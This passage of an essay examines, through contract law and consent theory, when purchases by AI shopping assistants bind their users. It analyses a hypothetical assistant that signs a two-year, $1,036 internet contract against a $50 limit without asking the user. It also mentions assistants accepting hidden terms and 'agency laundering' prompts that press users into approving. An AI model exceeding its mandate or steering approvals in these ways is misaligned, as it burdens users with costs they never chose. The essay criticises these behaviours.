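Even a user who writes careful instructions will leave gaps. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart on the two handicaps of anyone who makes rules for the future: "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose a user who wants a cheap internet connection doesn't know that companies sell two-year contracts for $1 down. A longer list of conditions could cover that. But the user may also never have considered whether a cheap connection is worth being unable to switch for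 two years. Instructions can't record a preference that the user hasn't formed, so the assistant has to ask.

A fair way to read a vague mandate is to ask which risks the user knowingly took. Someone who lets an assistant spend up to $50 on a purchase accepts that they might waste $50. The headphones therefore fall within the accepted risk, even if they are not household goods, but the internet plan does not. A defender can reply that every delegation brings surprises, and that the user could have written a narrower mandate. The diner didn't foresee the fish either, but they knew what the meal would cost and that the worst likely outcome was a dish they wouldn't enjoy.

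The plan also gives the internet company more power over the user's money than the assistant had. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires authority to stay within its original limits when one agent passes it to another. If the same rule applies when an assistant deals with a company, an assistant allowed to commit $50 at a time cannot entitle the company to collect $1,036.

A different objection is that the assistant made the decision, even though the user authorised it to act. *The Interposition Problem*, a 2026 post by Stefano Valente on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, describes a user who tells an assistant to "handle my inbox for the week". The assistant then sends a reply that commits the user to a financial arrangement. Valente thinks some acts should never be left to an assistant, even if the user agrees. His list includes "binding contractual commitments", which,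 taken literally, would cover even routine purchases such as detergent.

His method for sorting acts works better than his list. It sorts them by whether the user can reverse the act, how much is at stake, whether the act expresses who the user is, and whether there is time for a person to review it. Buying detergent raises no concern on any of these criteria. The 24-month broadband contract is expensive and hard to reverse, and the assistant can sign it in seconds, though a choice of broadband rarely expresses who the user is.

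### Terms that nobody read

An argument on the user's side starts from the contract's terms:

1. A contract is legitimate only if someone on the buyer's side understood its terms and could have refused them.
2. The user never saw the terms.
3. The assistant processed them, but a program does not understand or refuse anything in the sense that matters.
4. So nobody on the buyer's side understood the terms and could have refused them.
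5. So the contract is not legitimate.

If a purchase were legitimate only when someone understood the terms, almost no online purchase would be legitimate. In a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, only one or two in a thousand online software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. American courts usually enforce such terms anyway, as *Boilerplate's False Dichotomy* (2018) notes. If people can make legitimate purchases themselves without reading the terms, a user can't object to an assistant's purchase merely because the user didn't read them.

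In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American law professor Karl Llewellyn offered an explanation of how people can agree to terms they haven't read. The customer agrees specifically to the "dickered" terms, which the parties bargain over, and gives "blanket assent" to the standard form around them. That assent covers only terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and that "do not alter or eviscerate the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms". An insurance policy that covers burglary, for example, must not define burglary in the fine print so narrowly that it excludes most burglaries. In *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age*, Hillman and Rachlinski conclude that courts should apply the theory online just as they do on paper, together with the rules on unconscionability and reasonable expectations.

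When an assistant shops, it's hard to find any dickered terms. A person who buys headphones has chosen those headphones at that price, but the user in the example chose only the limits in the mandate. If blanket assent attaches to anything, it attaches to those limits, and the fine print must not alter their reasonable meaning. A clause on delivery times doesn't alter it, but a two-year minimum term turns a limit of "up to $50" into a commitment of $1,036, which seems at least as bad as the burglary policy. Printing the term in large type doesn't help, because the user never saw the page.

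Margaret Jane Radin, also an American law professor, thinks that commerce has outgrown Llewellyn's theory. A chapter title in Radin (2013), in *Boilerplate*, calls the loss of rights through standard terms "normative degradation". She restates her case in *Of Priors and Disconnects*, a reply to a review by Michelle Boardman:

- When the state enforces a contract, it coerces someone.
- What is supposed to justify the coercion is that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange that benefits both.
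- Much mass-market boilerplate, meaning standard terms that companies impose without negotiation, stretches that justification beyond the breaking point.
- So far, nobody has a better one.

Radin places contracts on a continuum and does not demand perfect understanding, which perhaps no real contract achieves. At the far end are clauses that people don't know exist and clauses that remove every workable means of redress. She doubts that blanket assent protects people from the second kind. If a nursing home's fine print excludes all liability, the home has less reason to be careful, so the customer may get worse care than they thought they were buying.

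Boardman takes a more permissive view in the review that Radin quotes. She argues that adults agree to a trade if they prefer it to not trading and make it without being coerced or deceived. In her view, they know the fine print exists and don't expect it to differ much from what they imagine. Radin replies that she knows of no research showing that consumers generally have such an understanding.

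Boardman's definition assumes that the buyer is present. The sleeping user did not prefer buying the headphones to not trading, because they never considered the headphones. An assistant's purchases are therefore harder to justify than ordinary ones, even on a definition that favours sellers. A seller could answer that the user preferred to delegate and that this preference covers every trade that follows, but the purchase's legitimacy would then depend on whether the mandate covered it.

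An assistant can read far more of the terms than a person would. Whether this counts as understanding matters less than whether it leads to a refusal. If the user tells the assistant to ask before accepting any minimum contract length, and it stops at an internet plan that has one, the user has in effect refused through the assistant. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) makes a related point about European law, that software has no will of its own, so it is always a person who consents.

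Rida also rejects the idea that the law should expect more of consumers because they have an assistant. If it did, a company could bury harsher terms behind more links and argue that the assistant could read them. The assistants in the dark-pattern experiments often missed or accepted hidden terms, which is another reason to reject the idea.

The argument from unread terms therefore holds only in a weaker form. Someone on the user's side must have been able to discover the surprising terms and refuse them, and an assistant can fill that role only if it actually stops when it finds such terms. People who believe that only a human can agree to anything will want a stricter requirement, but they would also have to apply it to a standing order for milk placed by a computer, and few of them would.

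Assistants could even make the theory of blanket assent more convincing. In *Castles in the Air*, Meiklejohn (1994) finds the theory most appealing when both parties are bureaucracies that standardise many of their transactions. A provider would bring household shopping closer to that model if it screened shops' terms for all its users and published a list of clauses that its assistant never accepts, but it would also be deciding which terms millions of people accept.

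### Defaults that bind millions

Every provider has to choose defaults, such as the spending limit its assistant suggests, the events that make it ask and the clauses it accepts. Some critics would say that users' consent is not enough to justify them:

1. A few companies choose the defaults.
2. Most users leave them unchanged, so the defaults shape contracts that bind millions.
3. Rules with that reach need a justification that the public could accept, in addition to each user's agreement.
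4. The companies have not given one.
5. So a contract made under such defaults can lack legitimacy even if the user consented.

Radin explains why a contract might not be legitimate even if each person agreed to it. Many companies' terms contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Boardman thinks the average consumer gives up almost nothing by accepting one, because they will probably never sue. Radin answers that even people who never go to court benefit from living in a society where the law protects them from harm by others. She would therefore have judges consider how many people a clause affects, along with what right it removes and how good the consent was. In *Boilerplate: A Threat to the Rule of Law?* (2013), she argues that rights to a legal remedy are central to what the state owes the public, so fine print should not be able to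 remove them so easily. An assistant that accepted arbitration by default would spread the clause further without any legislature having voted on it.

Abiri doubts that companies can fix this by improving their procedures. Meta set up an Oversight Board, modelled on a court, to review its decisions about what people may post. In his view, such a body can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but not Meta's having that power in the first place. A provider that set up a fair appeals panel for bad purchases would be in the same position. He recommends setting the rules in institutions the public already recognises, explaining them in familiar terms, and guaranteeing impartial review.

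The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money, even if that made them slower. Three-quarters considered automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI very important. The organisation campaigns for public input into AI, and it doesn't explain in its summary how it chose the participants. Although a survey can't authorise an assistant to spend a user's money, a provider that never gives refunds and whose assistant rarely asks before acting would have trouble claiming public support.

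Defenders of the companies can answer that shopping differs from government because users choose their assistant, can change its settings and can leave. A provider with bad defaults should lose customers to its competitors, and on this view ordinary consumer law deals with the rest. Rida points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already bans deceptive interfaces that materially impair a free and informed choice, and that the old rules on mistake, fraud and duress still apply.

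Assistants might also strengthen consumers as a group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that AI agents could act as advocates, helping people resist overreach by companies and governments collectively. If millions of assistants avoided shops with arbitration clauses, those shops would have a strong reason to drop the clauses.

Choice and competition can correct only the differences that people can see, though. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model hardly noticed that they were getting worse prices. Radin notes that the software-licence study also casts doubt on the theory that a few careful readers keep terms fair for everyone else. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that people will differ in whether they have an assistant at all, how good it is and how many they can run. Some users may be able to afford only a free assistant with poor defaults.

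Consumer law is the better answer, because it can supply the public justification the companies lack. If an elected legislature requires assistants to ask before accepting any automatic renewal, users no longer live under a rule a company invented. The argument is therefore weaker in the European Union than in the United States, because EU public bodies have already limited what sellers can put in their terms.

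The argument also applies to fewer purchases than its wording suggests. A default of reordering soap harms nobody else and needs no public debate. The argument is strongest against defaults that weaken a protection everyone shares, or that expose everyone to the same trick. Kang warns of the second risk, that manipulation which once misled individual shoppers could affect millions of assistants.

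### Judging the three purchases

The four conditions give different results for the detergent, the headphones and the internet plan:

| Condition | Detergent, $18 | Headphones, $49 | Internet plan, $1,036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorisation covered it | Yes | Doubtful | A household service, but far above the limit |
| Someone on the user's side could have known the terms | Yes | Yes, if the page showed the final-sale condition | The assistant could have, but it didn't ask the user |
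| The user can contest and undo it | Usually | Can complain, but an American user can't return them | Not after any withdrawal period |
| Someone answers for it | The shop | The seller, if the user can reach it, and perhaps the provider | The company for the service, but nobody clearly for the decision to sign up |

The detergent purchase is legitimate on any reasonable view. Only someone who thinks a human must decide on every purchase would object, and an assistant with a spending limit would not suit that person.

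People could reasonably disagree about the headphones. Some would say the user accepted the risk of occasionally wasting up to $50 in return for not having to shop. Others would say the user accepted the risk of a disappointing household product, but not of an unreturnable one from a stranger. A user may also have good reason to pay an innocent seller and equally good reason to expect a refund from the assistant's provider, so the purchase can bind the user without leaving them to bear the loss alone.

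The internet plan exceeded the user's mandate because it committed them to twenty times the limit, and they had no chance to refuse it. Its one serious defence is that the mandate included services, so this kind of service was arguably within it, companies commonly sell household services under long contracts, and this plan was the cheapest in the area. Someone who wanted a connection and had no plans to move might be glad of it. If the same plan had run from month to month, with a reminder before each payment, the disagreement would be much closer to the one about the headphones.

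### Approval after the purchase

A user's later approval can sometimes make legitimate a commitment that was not legitimate at the start. In law, ratification depends largely on whether the user knew the material facts. Whether approval is enough morally is harder to judge, because a user can know all the facts and still have no real choice.

Suppose two users discover that their assistants have bought the headphones. The first is offered a full refund but decides to keep them. The second learns that the sale is final and keeps them too. Only the first has shown that they accept the purchase, because the second would have lost the money either way.

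David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not freely consent to the captain's authority merely because he doesn't jump into the sea.

Approval therefore counts most when the user can easily refuse. For the internet plan, the assistant's provider would have to tell the user about the full $1,036 and offer a way out, at its own expense if the internet company won't release the user. The assistant must also ask for approval neutrally. Valente uses the term "agency laundering" for prompts that make refusal so difficult that the user formally approves but the assistant really decides. Desai and Riedl want assistants to explain their actions beforehand as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent a purchase instead of approving it late.

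Approving a purchase afterwards also covers only that purchase. A user who keeps a shirt that the assistant was told not to buy has accepted the shirt, but can still complain about the assistant and hasn't given it permission to do the same again. Valente worries that people who regularly approve things afterwards will become "post-hoc" ratifiers of decisions they used to make themselves. One user's approval can't justify a default that harms other people.

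Silence is weaker evidence of acceptance than approval is. It suggests acceptance only if the user knew about the purchase, could easily have objected and would probably have done so if they minded. A user who finds the same detergent under the sink every month, and uses it, meets all three conditions. A user who sees a $1 charge on a card statement and ignores it has not learned of the two-year contract behind it. If they then pay $45 a month for half a year without complaint, they clearly know about the plan, but their silence is still weak evidence if they can't leave, because they have little to gain by objecting.
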